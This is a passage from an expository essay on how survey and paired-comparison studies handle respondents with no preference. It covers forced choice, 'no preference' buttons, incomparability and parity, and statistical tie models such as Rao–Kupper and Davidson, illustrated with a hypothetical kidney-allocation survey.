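In the comparison between women and men, 3 percent of participants valued women more highly and 2 percent valued men more highly. If everyone else had flipped a coin, about 51 percent would have picked the women and the gap would have been 0.03. With the observed t of 0.82, about 81 percent would have picked the women and the gap would have been 1.48.

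Defenders of forced choice can reply that most participants may have preferred to help women but did not admit it while they could call the groups equal. Erlandsson and colleagues lean towards this view, and write that some moral preferences stay hidden until people have to choose. But they also suspect, while calling the idea speculative, that people mainly want to express whatever is socially acceptable. On that account, calling men and women equal is the safest answer, and when that answer is unavailable, helping women is easier to justify than helping men. They also note that people may have stayed too close to the 100 printed beside the blank, which would make some real preferences look like ties.

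The forced answers alone cannot settle this, because f is the same on either reading.

### An indifferent population or a divided one

Even when people with no preference do choose at random, a 50–50 split is ambiguous. A hundred of them will split about evenly, but so will a group in which 50 people firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. The fitted gap between A and B is about zero in both cases. If a hospital gives the kidney to A, it disappoints nobody in the first group but half of the second.

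Savage's small bonus would distinguish the two populations. If patient B gained an extra month of life, all the indifferent people would pick B, but hardly any of the divided ones would change their choice. The fitted model makes the same prediction for both populations, and for people who flip coins because they find the patients incomparable. If an extra month has a weight of 0.1, for example, the model predicts that 52.5 percent of each group will pick B.

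Asking the same question again would help identify people who flip coins, because they would change their answer about half the time, but it would not identify people who break ties by a rule. In Slovic's second experiment, 80 percent of participants gave the same answer a week later, although they were choosing between options they had made equal themselves.

### What happens to exchange rates

General carelessness shrinks every weight equally, so it leaves exchange rates unchanged. A lack of preference usually distorts them, because both s_0 and t vary from one attribute to another.

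Suppose everyone has a preference about dependants, and 75 percent pick the patient with one more. A dependant then has a weight of 1.10. Suppose also that when patients differ by one weekly drink, 15 percent of respondents prefer the lighter drinker, 5 percent prefer the heavier drinker and 80 percent have no preference, as in the earlier example. The weight of a drink then depends on how the 80 percent choose. If they flip coins, a dependant offsets about five and a half drinks. If they all pick the lighter drinker, a dependant offsets little more than a third of a drink. If they are dropped from the drinking question, a dependant offsets exactly one drink. Respondents' opinions about dependants and drinking are the same in all three calculations.

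The distortion can be worse when people never trade one attribute for another. In a hypothetical survey, respondents choose between pairs of hospital programmes that differ in how many lives they save and how much their patients drink. The respondents follow a lexicographic rule: they prefer the programme that saves more lives, and consider drinking only when both save the same number. They also press the wrong button 5 percent of the time.

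When the programmes save the same number of lives but patients in one have one fewer drink a week, 95 percent of respondents choose that programme, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each weekly drink a weight of −2.94. When the patients drink the same amount and one programme saves an extra life, 95 percent choose the extra life, so a life has a weight of +2.94. By these weights, one weekly drink cancels out one life. If a programme saves an extra life but its patients have two more drinks a week, the model predicts that 95 percent will choose the other programme, when in fact 95 percent would choose the extra life.

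The survey could also include pairs in which the programme that saves an extra life has patients who have one more drink. If all three kinds of pair are equally common, the maximum likelihood estimate is two drinks per life. This is still absurd, since it implies that most people would give up a life to avoid three drinks. But the researcher now has a warning, because the model no longer fits. When the programmes differ only in lives, it predicts that 1 respondent in 100 will choose the programme that saves fewer, but 5 do. Without the conflicting pairs, the model would have reproduced every split exactly.

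The answers would be the same if the respondents had no preference when the lives are equal and used the drinks only to break the tie. Calling this a slight preference would move them from s_0 to s_A, but it would not correct the exchange rate, because people can follow a very slight preference very consistently.

Rules of this kind are common in some surveys. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* analyses people's preferences between personal computers and finds that two-thirds of the people used some kind of lexicographic rule, although only one in five used the standard version. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked people about improvements to the Irish countryside and found that many ranked the attributes and chose by that ranking. Campbell and colleagues warn that ignoring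 such rules biases the estimates, including estimates of what people would pay for each improvement.

A willingness to pay is an exchange rate between an attribute and money. Researchers infer it from how survey respondents' support for an improvement falls as the price rises. Leamer and Lustig, in *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs*, stress that researchers need a formal model of how people choose, as well as the survey answers, to estimate this rate. If they assume that everyone weighs costs against benefits, they will get a price even from respondents who never did.

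*Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* describes a similar problem in health care. In a model where everyone trades waiting time against other attributes, any reduction in waiting is a benefit. If patients care only about whether the wait meets some target, the model will overestimate the effectiveness of a policy that shortens the wait without meeting the target, because those patients gain nothing from it.

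## Offering a third answer: what it can mean and how to ask for it

The most direct way to find out how many people have no preference is to let them say so. A researcher can add a third button to the kidney survey, but whatever label she chooses, some people will press it for reasons the label doesn't mention.

### Equal or incomparable

Suppose a respondent presses "no preference" for two patients who would each gain ten years from a transplant. Patient A is 30 and has no children, and patient B is 45 and has two. The respondent may think their claims are equal, or she may be unable to weigh youth against parenthood. To find out which, the researcher asks again, but this time patient A would gain ten years and one month.

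A's claim is now slightly stronger than it was. If the respondent thought the two claims were exactly equal before the change, she should now think A's is stronger than B's. If she still has no preference, she can't have thought they were equal. In symbols, A ~ B and A⁺ ≻ A together imply A⁺ ≻ B, where ~ stands for indifference, ≻ for strict preference and A⁺ for the improved A.

This small-improvement test uses the same kind of bonus as Savage's. If the survey has a third button and offers the extra month to each patient in turn, researchers can tell strict preference, indifference and incomparability apart from the answers.

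| Respondent's view of A and B | Answer when A gains the month | Answer when B gains the month |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A by more than a month's worth | A | A |
| Indifferent | A | B |
| Finds them incomparable | No preference | No preference |

An indifferent person might press "no preference" again because a month seems too little to bother with. The researcher can check this by asking her to choose between A⁺ and A, although a month is easier to notice when it is the only difference. A respondent may also press it again because she believes that one claim is stronger but doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two distant towers is taller still won't know after a builder adds a brick to one of them, but their heights are still comparable.

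*The Possibility of Parity* (Ruth Chang, 2002) argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this fourth relation being on a par. Philosophers have often assumed that such things are incomparable. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. They aren't equally creative either, since a slight improvement in one would not make him more creative than the other. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative, and then improves him in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that no such step could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

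One objection is that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to destroy the heap, although removing enough of them does. The philosopher John Broome has argued that hard cases are vague, so it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang replies that people can settle a vague case arbitrarily, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to call a borderline man bald, but that tossing a coin between two very different careers seems to leave something unresolved. If she is right, some respondents who find two patients on a par may refuse a coin flip that an indifferent respondent would accept.

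Chang calls two things "incomparable" only if neither is better, they are not equal, and they are not on a par. On the usual, broader definition, parity is a kind of incomparability. The small-improvement test cannot separate parity from the other kinds, because in all of them a slightly improved option may still not be better than the other. Like the other kinds, parity cannot be represented on a single utility scale.

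Economists have run the test with real money. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which subjects were offered a lottery or a sum of cash. A subject could commit at once to a slightly improved lottery or a slightly larger sum, or keep the original two options open for a week. Someone who prefers one of the originals, or is indifferent between them, does better by committing to an improved option. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted keeping both options open as a sign of incomparability. It could also mean that the subject expected her need for cash to change during the week.

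### Other reasons not to choose

People sometimes decline to choose because both options are good. Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Others decline because both options are bad. A respondent who must say whether a driverless car should hit a child or two pensioners may not want to endorse either outcome.

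A respondent may also have a preference but not want to be responsible for the result. She may think that patient A has the stronger claim but that a doctor should decide. Another may refuse to choose because he thinks a hospital must not take drinking into account.

The small-improvement test can misclassify both. The man who objects to counting drinks may be willing to count years of life, so he switches to whichever patient gains the extra month. He looks indifferent, although he has a firm view about drinking that the hospital would want to know. The woman who wants a doctor to decide keeps pressing the third button, so she appears to find the patients incomparable even though she can rank them.

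The reason people choose a third answer affects what a decision-maker should do next. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, points out that a community leader can act at once if people are indifferent, but may do better to wait and inform them if they are undecided. But information won't help everyone who is undecided. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the economist Amartya Sen distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. A leaflet about the effects of alcohol on a transplanted kidney might help someone whose incompleteness is tentative, but would do little for someone who knows the facts and cannot weigh them against fairness.

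Refusals can also follow a pattern. Gerasimou cites the political scientist Matthew Hitt, who argues that the US Supreme Court avoids complex cases to keep its rulings consistent. If the justices were indifferent between complex and simple cases, we would expect them to hear both kinds about equally often. A survey researcher can likewise check which pairs of patients lead people to choose the third answer. If people choose it mainly when the patients differ in how much they drink, an objection to judging patients by their drinking is a more likely explanation than fatigue.

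### An experiment with two ways of not choosing

Gerasimou gave his subjects separate ways to express indifference and indecision. Between 2019 and 2021, 282 people in a laboratory in St Andrews saw 50 menus of two, three or four options. Every option was a pair of £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and restaurants. Subjects could express indifference by ticking several options on the same menu. In the forced treatment they had to tick at least one, while in the free treatment they could also express indecision by answering "I'm not choosing now".

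Each subject started with £2.40. At the end, a computer drew one of her menus at random, and she received an option from it.

| Earlier answer on the drawn menu | How she gets her gift cards | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked some options, and now takes one of them | Her choice | £2.40 |
| Ticked some options, and now takes a different one | Her choice | £1.20 |
| Ticked every option | Random draw | £2.40 |
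| Did not choose (free treatment only) | Her choice | £2.10 |

When a menu has two options, ticking both leaves the choice to chance. An indifferent subject loses nothing by doing this, but a subject who prefers one option risks getting the other. An undecided subject can also tick both, or she can pay 30p to postpone the choice, although she will learn nothing new about the cards before she makes it. The scheme is weaker on larger menus. Someone who ticks two options out of four makes the final choice herself, so ticking an inferior option as well takes only a little extra effort, as Gerasimou acknowledges.

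On two-option menus, subjects in the free treatment ticked one option 74.5 percent of the time, ticked both 13.5 percent of the time and postponed 12 percent of the time. In the forced treatment, where they could not postpone, they ticked one option 83.8 percent of the time and both 16.2 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the postponements became single picks and a quarter became ties. Letting subjects tick both options therefore seems to miss many who are undecided. The comparison is imperfect because the two treatments took place on different dates.

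Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each subject's answers. He considered three rules. People with complete preferences, who can rank any two options or call them equal, tick the best option on the menu or all those tied for best. People with incomplete preferences may either tick every option that nothing else on the menu beats, or choose only when some option is at least as good as all the others and otherwise postpone.

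For each menu, he compared the options a subject ticked with those a rule predicted. The penalty was the share of options in either set that were not in both. If the rule predicted a and b and the subject ticked only a, the penalty was one half. He counted a subject as well described by the rule if her penalties over the 50 menus totaled no more than 5. Simulated subjects who chose at random never had a total below 13.

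| Best description | Forced treatment | Free treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Incomplete preferences, ticks everything unbeaten | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Incomplete preferences, postpones when nothing is best | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| None of the three fits well | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

Gerasimou classified 44 of the 74 well-described subjects in the free treatment as having incomplete preferences, but only 16 of the 77 in the forced treatment. This is roughly what we would expect if the forced format hides incomparability, because subjects cannot postpone a choice in it. These counts may slightly understate incompleteness in both treatments, because Gerasimou counted a subject as having complete preferences whenever that rule fitted as well as another.

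Indifference was common. Among the 151 well-described subjects, the best-fitting preferences included at least one tie for 60 of the 77 in the forced treatment and 59 of the 74 in the free one. A model that allows only strict, complete preferences would therefore misdescribe most of these people.

Larger menus can work like a small-improvement test. Suppose a subject ticks both x and y when they are the only options, and the researcher then adds y⁺, which she prefers to y. If she is indifferent between x and y, she must also prefer y⁺ to x, so she ticks only y⁺. If she finds x and y incomparable, she may tick both x and y⁺ and leave out y. But the same answers also fit someone who never regards any two options as equal and is undecided about every pair she doesn't rank. Postponing helps remove this ambiguity. Under the third rule, a subject accepts or rejects equal options together, and never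 picks either of two incomparable ones while both are available. Of the 37 subjects who fitted this rule, 30 had both ties and incomparable pairs.

Their incomparability was not always stable. Gerasimou fitted the first and last 25 menus separately. Only 15 of the 74 well-described subjects in the free treatment matched the same rule in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from incomplete to complete preferences, perhaps because they worked out what they liked while choosing, and 8 moved the other way. A third answer near the start of a survey may therefore mean only that the respondent hasn't worked out a preference yet.

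### Whether forcing makes choices less consistent

If undecided people must choose, their choices may contradict one another. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this in two experiments with five audio headsets. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could postpone for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. The researchers deducted the fee only if the subject won a headset and had postponed on the menu drawn for her. In the first experiment, subjects could try the headsets before making their final choice, so postponing might have been a sensible way to get information. In the second, they learned nothing new before that choice.

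About a third of those who could postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed on nearly half of the menus. In the combined data from the experiments, 71 percent of the 154 people in the free group were perfectly consistent in the choices they did make, compared with 57 percent of the 128 in the forced group. The gap was 14 percentage points in each experiment, but it was statistically significant only when the data were combined.

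People who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same menus, and subtracted the share who were consistent by luck. This removed most of the gap, leaving corrected figures of 61 percent for the free group and 57 percent for the forced group. A separate experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency between forced and free groups.

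The effect of forcing may be concentrated among people who generally find decisions difficult. Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave their subjects a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among the most decisive third, 70 percent were consistent when forced to choose and 72 percent when free to postpone. Among the least decisive third, the figures were 47 and 78 percent. The same caution applies here, because people who postponed had higher indecisiveness scores.

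In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, choices were also more consistent in the free treatment, where 17 of 135 subjects were perfectly consistent, compared with 5 of 138 in the forced treatment. Subjects in the forced treatment tended to choose options nearer the top of the list.

### What a "don't know" button costs

Survey researchers have long worried that a third answer attracts people who do have preferences. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The less education respondents had, the more the "no opinion" answer attracted them. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, by Elkjær and Wlezien, reports that the 2002 study found the option encouraged satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without doing the work needed for a good one, and that it reduced the usable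 sample without improving the answers. Many survey organisations stopped offering it.

Elkjær and Wlezien repeated the test online in 2022 with 4,810 Americans, who said whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. Respondents without the "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with it gave no opinion on 15 percent of theirs. The figure was between 6 and 13 percent on most policies, but 20 percent on capital gains tax and 38.5 percent on the estate tax. Permission to skip is therefore a poor substitute for a visible third answer. One respondent complained that an answer given without that option should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

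Adding a "don't know" button barely changed the balance between support and opposition among people who expressed an opinion. On average the majority grew by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The changes were larger among people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it.

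Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the tie-breaking share. Average support across the eight policies, counting everyone in the sample, was 67.3 percent without the button and 58.8 percent with it. The button drew 14.9 percent of answers and lowered support by 8.5 points, so about 57 percent of those answers would otherwise have been "support". This is fairly close to a coin flip, but an average over eight policies can hide cues that push answers in opposite directions.

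Elkjær and Wlezien also found that people who could say "don't know" but gave an opinion were more confident in it. They interpret this as evidence that forced respondents express preferences they don't have. But confidence would also rise if people with weak but genuine preferences chose "don't know" because it was easier, leaving only the opinions of people with strong preferences. A third answer also lets people avoid admitting an unpopular view. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found this on questions about racial integration.

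### "Neither" is a different answer

Choice experiments in health research ask patients to choose between treatments that differ in attributes such as waiting time, side effects and cost. Many include an opt-out such as "neither" or "keep my current treatment", because patients can refuse what a doctor offers. Without an opt-out, the survey would count someone who would refuse both treatments as wanting one of them.

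An opt-out shows that a respondent prefers no treatment to either treatment, but not whether she is indifferent between the two. Suppose a patient's utility is 2 for treatment A, 1 for treatment B and 3 for no treatment. She opts out even though she strictly prefers A to B. Another patient's utility is 4 for each treatment and 0 for no treatment. He is indifferent between A and B but will never opt out, so he still has to break the tie, as he would in a forced choice.

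A researcher who needs both kinds of information can ask two questions. The patient first says whether she prefers A, prefers B or considers them equal, and then says whether she would accept the one she chose or prefer no treatment. In the kidney survey, "neither" would literally mean wasting the kidney, and hardly any respondent who asks for a coin flip means that.

### Identical samples

Food companies often ask consumers which of two products they prefer. ASTM's *E2263-12*, a 2012 standard for such tests, lets researchers either force a choice, even if the taster picks at random, or offer a "no preference" option and analyse the data differently. Researchers can check how well this option works by serving two samples of the same product, called a placebo pair.

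Many tasters still report a preference when they can answer "no preference". In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority did so for samples that were supposed to be identical. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues describe it as well established that a sizeable proportion of people will do this, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. For *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) gave 90 consumers crisps and fruit drinks in three kinds of test, one of which used placebo pairs. Fewer than 30 percent chose "no preference" in any test.

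Some of these tasters may be reporting what they experienced. Two crisps from the same bag are not exactly alike, and in Thurstone's theory even the same crisp can make a different impression each time. But *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) describes a general tendency to state a preference, which makes researchers overestimate how many people have one. Asking people which sample is better may suggest to them that one sample is better.

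With a similar tilt, a third button would correct very little in the kidney survey. In the earlier example, 15 of 100 respondents prefer patient A, 5 prefer patient B and 80 have no preference. Suppose only 30 percent of the 80 press the third button and the rest flip coins. The file then contains 24 ties, 43 picks for A and 33 for B. Dropping the ties gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.26, compared with 0.20 when everyone had to choose and 1.10 among the people who have a preference.

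It would also be misleading to treat the 24 percent as the maximum share of people with no preference. Given the 55–45 split in the forced survey, that maximum would imply that at least 31 percent of respondents prefer A, when the true figure is 15 percent.

Researchers can use a placebo pair, two identical samples, as a baseline. Suppose 35 percent of people choose one sample, 35 percent choose the other, and 30 percent answer "no preference". Suppose also that 100 people who compare two different products split 40–32, with 28 answering "no preference". A difference this small from the baseline could easily be due to chance, even though 72 people stated a preference. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe another use for the placebo pair, identifying people who avoid the "no preference" answer and removing them from the analysis. But some of these people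 may have real preferences between the products that differ.

A kidney survey could include two patients with identical descriptions, as Erlandsson and colleagues did with two medical projects. Anyone reading carefully would notice the repetition, so the question would detect careless answers more reliably than it would detect subtle pressure to choose.

### What to write on the button

Each of the common labels captures some people with no preference and leaves others out.

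| Label | Literal meaning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Their claims are equal" | Indifference | Does not fit people who find the patients incomparable |
| "Flip a coin" | Chance should decide | Can reflect indifference, incomparability or a principle |
| "I can't say whose claim is stronger" | Incomparability or uncertainty | Attracts people who want to save effort |
| "I would rather not choose" | Refusal | Can hide a strict preference |

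"Equal" is the best label for fitting a model in which ties mean similar utilities. But it may also be the safest answer for respondents comparing men and women, or any groups they feel they ought to treat alike. Rewording it as "treat them equally" creates another ambiguity, because respondents may take it as a statement about fairness.

A coin flip has the advantage that a hospital could actually do it. But some people like randomising for its own sake. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which subjects could let a random device choose between two gambles. Half of the subjects used it more than once. In a later experiment, half of such people were never willing to pay for it, but about a third were always willing to pay a small amount, which they would have had no reason to do if they were merely indifferent.

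Several labels would help to separate these groups. Gerasimou's results support offering at least two, since most people who would have postponed seem to have picked one option when their only alternative was to tick both. But a longer list takes more time to read on every question, and it requires people to know why they are not choosing.

The researcher could instead offer one broad button, such as "no preference or can't decide", and ask for the reason afterwards. In their first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked after each choice between two headsets whether the subject preferred the one she took, found them equally good or had chosen for another reason. Savage would have objected to relying on what people say about their inner lives, and some respondents will invent a reason. If only the third button leads to another question, respondents may learn to avoid it. It is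 therefore better to ask for a reason after every answer, or after a random selection of answers that includes ordinary picks. Respondents then also have less reason to use the third button to save effort.

A different follow-up asks people who press the third button which patient they would pick if they had to. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a similar design by Cubitt and colleagues, who let people say they were unsure whether they preferred a lottery or a sum of money, then asked for their best estimate of the sum at which they would switch. In the kidney survey, the share of third-button respondents who then pick A directly estimates the tie-breaking share, t. This estimate could be biased, because someone who has just said she has no preference may choose more carelessly or more cautiously than someone who was never offered that option. Giving a random half of the sample the ordinary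 forced question would show whether this matters.

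## Fitting models that allow a tie

Once a survey includes a "no preference" option, the researcher must decide how ties should affect the scale. Suppose 100 people compare patients A and B, and 45 pick A, 25 pick B and 30 say they have no preference. Dropping the ties leaves 45 picks against 25 and a Bradley–Terry gap of ln(45/25) = 0.59. Counting each tie as half a vote for each patient gives A 60 votes and B 40, for a gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41.

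Both treatments reduce three kinds of answer to two before fitting. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model instead give ties their own probability.

### Ties as differences too small to notice

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one of these extensions in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retrace their reasoning. Some judges cannot express a real preference because their perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference. Rao and Kupper therefore kept the noisy impressions of the random utility model and added a threshold, τ. A person picks A if A's impression beats B's by more than τ, picks B if B's beats A's by more than τ, and otherwise reports a tie. The probability of picking A is

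P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + θ × exp(u(B))), where θ = exp(τ).

Swapping A and B in the formula gives P(B), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When the threshold is zero, θ is 1, the probability of a tie is zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

To fit the example, compare each kind of pick with all the other answers. The log-odds of picking A are the utility gap minus τ, and the log-odds of picking B are minus the gap minus τ:

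ln(45/55) = −0.20 = gap − τ

ln(25/75) = −1.10 = −gap − τ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives twice the gap, so the gap is 0.45. Adding them gives τ = 0.65, so θ = 1.91.

The same idea works for finer scales. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, using seven answers from a strong preference for one brand to a strong preference for the other. The model has three thresholds on each side of zero. The secretaries reported no preference when their impressions differed by less than 0.37, a mild preference up to 0.83, a moderate one up to 2.40 and a strong one beyond that. The model fitted the data well. With only three answers, it reduces to Rao and Kupper's model.

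A tie in this model is not quite indifference, because a person with a threshold may still report a tie after one option improves slightly. She may also report ties between A and B and between B and C but prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

### Ties that leave the odds alone

In 1970, Roger Davidson started instead from the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other answers are available. If 9 people pick A for every 5 who pick B, adding a "no preference" button may take people from both groups, but the rest should still split 9 to 5. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule because, as people become more reluctant to choose, those who still do increasingly agree. With a utility gap of 0.45, its odds of A over B are 1.57 when the threshold is zero, 1.8 at the fitted threshold,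 and close to 2.45 when the threshold is very high.

Davidson kept Luce's odds and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, where an option's strength is exp(u). The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The three probabilities are then in the proportions

A : B : tie = exp(u(A)) : exp(u(B)) : ν × √(exp(u(A)) × exp(u(B))).

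The number ν controls how common ties are. Two equally strong options tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and the probability falls as the options move apart. In the example,

gap = ln(45/25) = 0.59

ν = 30 / √(45 × 25) = 0.89.

Chen and colleagues write 2ν where Davidson wrote ν, so their value would be half as large.

| Treatment | Utility gap | Share for A predicted if everyone had to choose |
|---|---|---|
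| Drop the ties | 0.59 | 64% |
| Davidson | 0.59 | 64% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.45 | 61% |
| Half a vote to each side | 0.41 | 60% |

The last column comes from removing the tie from each model. The implied tie-breaking share is 0.64 for the first two treatments, 0.53 for Rao–Kupper and 0.50 for half votes. None of the four allows for a cue that sways only people who have no preference.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that if the Rao–Kupper model is true but a forced format makes people break ties at random, the Bradley–Terry gap is always too small. In the example, the paper's formula reduces the gap from 0.45 to 0.41, the half-vote figure.

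### How much the choice of model matters

The two models measure utility in different units, so they disagree less than 0.59 and 0.45 suggest. Suppose a patient C stands as far below B as B stands below A. For a comparison of A with C, Davidson's model predicts 55 picks for A, 17 for C and 28 ties. The Rao–Kupper model predicts 56, 18 and 26. A survey would need thousands of respondents to tell these predictions apart. Bradley also found that the two models give very similar results in applications, and he called the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

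The methods of handling ties give more varied results when ties are more common. In the earlier example, with 15 people for A, 5 for B and 80 ties, Davidson's model gives a gap of 1.10, the same as dropping the ties, while Rao–Kupper gives 0.60 and counting ties as half votes gives 0.20. If every pair had about the same share of ties, these differences would matter little, because all the gaps would grow or shrink roughly together and the exchange rates would barely change. The exchange rates can change much more when some pairs have many more ties than others.

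To find out which model better describes her respondents, a researcher can vary how inviting the third button's label is. If a more inviting label draws more ties but leaves the odds of picking A over B unchanged, the result supports Davidson's model. If the remaining picks become more lopsided, it supports Rao and Kupper's.

### What ties add with three or more options

With only two options, the picks determine the utility gap in Davidson's model and the ties determine only ν, so dropping the ties gives the same gap. With three or more options, all pairs share one ν, so a higher share of ties in one pair than in the others is evidence that its two options are close in utility.

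| Pair | Picks for the first | Picks for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| B and C | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| A and C | 56 | 14 | 30 |

Without the ties, A's utility is 1.10 higher than B's, and B's is 0.29 higher than C's. These utilities exactly reproduce the odds in all three pairs, but the 80 people who tied A and B do not affect them.

Davidson's model gives a gap of 0.71 both between A and B and between B and C. The ties bring A and B closer together, while B and C move apart because they tied less often than the average pair. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain why such results occur. At the maximum of the likelihood, the model matches the total number of ties and, for each option, its wins plus half its ties. A has 126 such points, B has 100 and C has 74, so B is exactly halfway between A and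 C. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, ranking by utility always gives the same order as ranking by points. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option therefore gives the same order as Davidson's model, but not the same distances.

This example also shows the limits of the method. The fitted model predicts 48 ties between A and B, 48 between B and C and 44 between A and C, but the actual numbers were 80, 30 and 30. The model cannot match them because its probability of a tie changes slowly with the gap in utility. With ν = 0.89, equal options tie 31 percent of the time, and options whose utilities differ by 2 still tie 22 percent of the time. A researcher who checks the fit would reject the model here, and should not trust the 0.71 any more than the 1.10.

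She could improve the fit by giving each pair its own ν. But the ties would then stop affecting the utilities, just as if she had dropped them. Ties affect the utilities only through the assumption that different pairs share the same tendency to tie.

The assumption can determine the exchange rate between two attributes. In the earlier example, 75 percent of people favour the patient with one more dependant and nobody ties, while a difference of one weekly drink produces 15 picks for the patient who drinks less, 5 for the other and 80 ties. A dependant offsets one drink if each question has its own ν, but about five and a half drinks if they share one. The larger figure seems more sensible because most people didn't care about the drink, but the shared model fits these data very badly.

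### Cautious and decisive respondents

The models so far give everyone the same threshold, but some people press the third button whenever they are in doubt, while others hardly ever press it. The table shows what the Rao–Kupper model predicts for two respondents if each could answer the question 100 times afresh. Both have the same utilities, with a gap of 0.45 in favour of A.

| Respondent | Threshold τ | Picks for A | Picks for B | Ties |
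|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.25 | 55 | 33 | 12 |
| Cautious | 1.90 | 19 | 9 | 72 |

Counting each tie as half a vote gives a gap of 0.44 for the decisive respondent and 0.21 for the cautious one. The smaller gap reflects the cautious respondent's greater readiness to report a tie, not a weaker preference. The cautious respondent's few picks favour A by two to one, whereas an indifferent respondent's picks would split about evenly.

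Dropping ties creates a different problem, because decisive people then supply most of the data. Suppose half of a group is decisive and leans towards A, and the other half is cautious and leans equally strongly towards B. The group is evenly balanced, but the decisive half makes three times as many picks, so dropping the ties puts A ahead by 0.20. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option reduces this lead to 0.12, and fitting a Rao–Kupper model with one shared threshold reduces it to 0.14.

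The remedy is to estimate a threshold for each person, which requires many answers from each. Researchers usually assume that the thresholds follow a common distribution, so the estimate for someone who has answered only a few questions is close to the average. Including some easy pairs also helps. A respondent who declares a tie between patients with different drinking habits probably cares little about drinking if they readily pick a patient who would gain twenty years from a transplant over one who would gain two. If they hesitate even over that easy pair, they are probably cautious in general.

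If a person ties every pair, we cannot infer her utilities from the data. She may have a very high threshold, have no preferences among the patients, or object to the exercise.

Repeated answers from one person also affect the margin of error. Agresti points out that the 30 secretaries each judged every pair of ribbons, so their answers may not have been independent. The estimates still converge on the right values if the model is correct, but the usual standard errors are wrong. A researcher who treats 40 answers from each of 25 people as 1,000 independent answers will usually be too confident about what the wider population thinks.

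### When ties do not mean closeness

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's both assume that ties become more likely as utilities get closer, and adding personal thresholds does not remove this assumption. Where researchers have checked it, closeness has often been only part of the explanation for ties.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 chess games between tournament players with similar ratings. For the same rating difference, draws were more common when both players were strong. Glickman therefore lets the tie term in Davidson's model grow with the pair's average strength. He says analysts rarely use the standard models with ties because they fit real data poorly. A survey could show a similar pattern if people found it harder to choose between two strong claims than between two weak ones.

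People who compare two chatbots' answers to the same query can often declare a draw, and rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the chatbots are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that the query's difficulty and subjectivity predict draws better than how close the chatbots' ratings are. For example, both chatbots are likely to succeed on an easy query.

In moral surveys, the share of ties may depend on how strongly the considerations conflict, as well as on the utility gap. For example, one pair of patients might be almost identical, while another pairs a young, childless patient with an older parent of two. If the weights for age and dependants cancel out, the utility gap is zero in both pairs, and the models predict the same share of ties. But people who can't weigh youth against parenthood will tie far more often on the second pair. The models also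 predict that, with the threshold of 0.65 from the first example, improving one option by 1.5 on the utility scale should lead 70 percent of people to pick the improved patient. People who find the two claims incomparable may still choose a tie.

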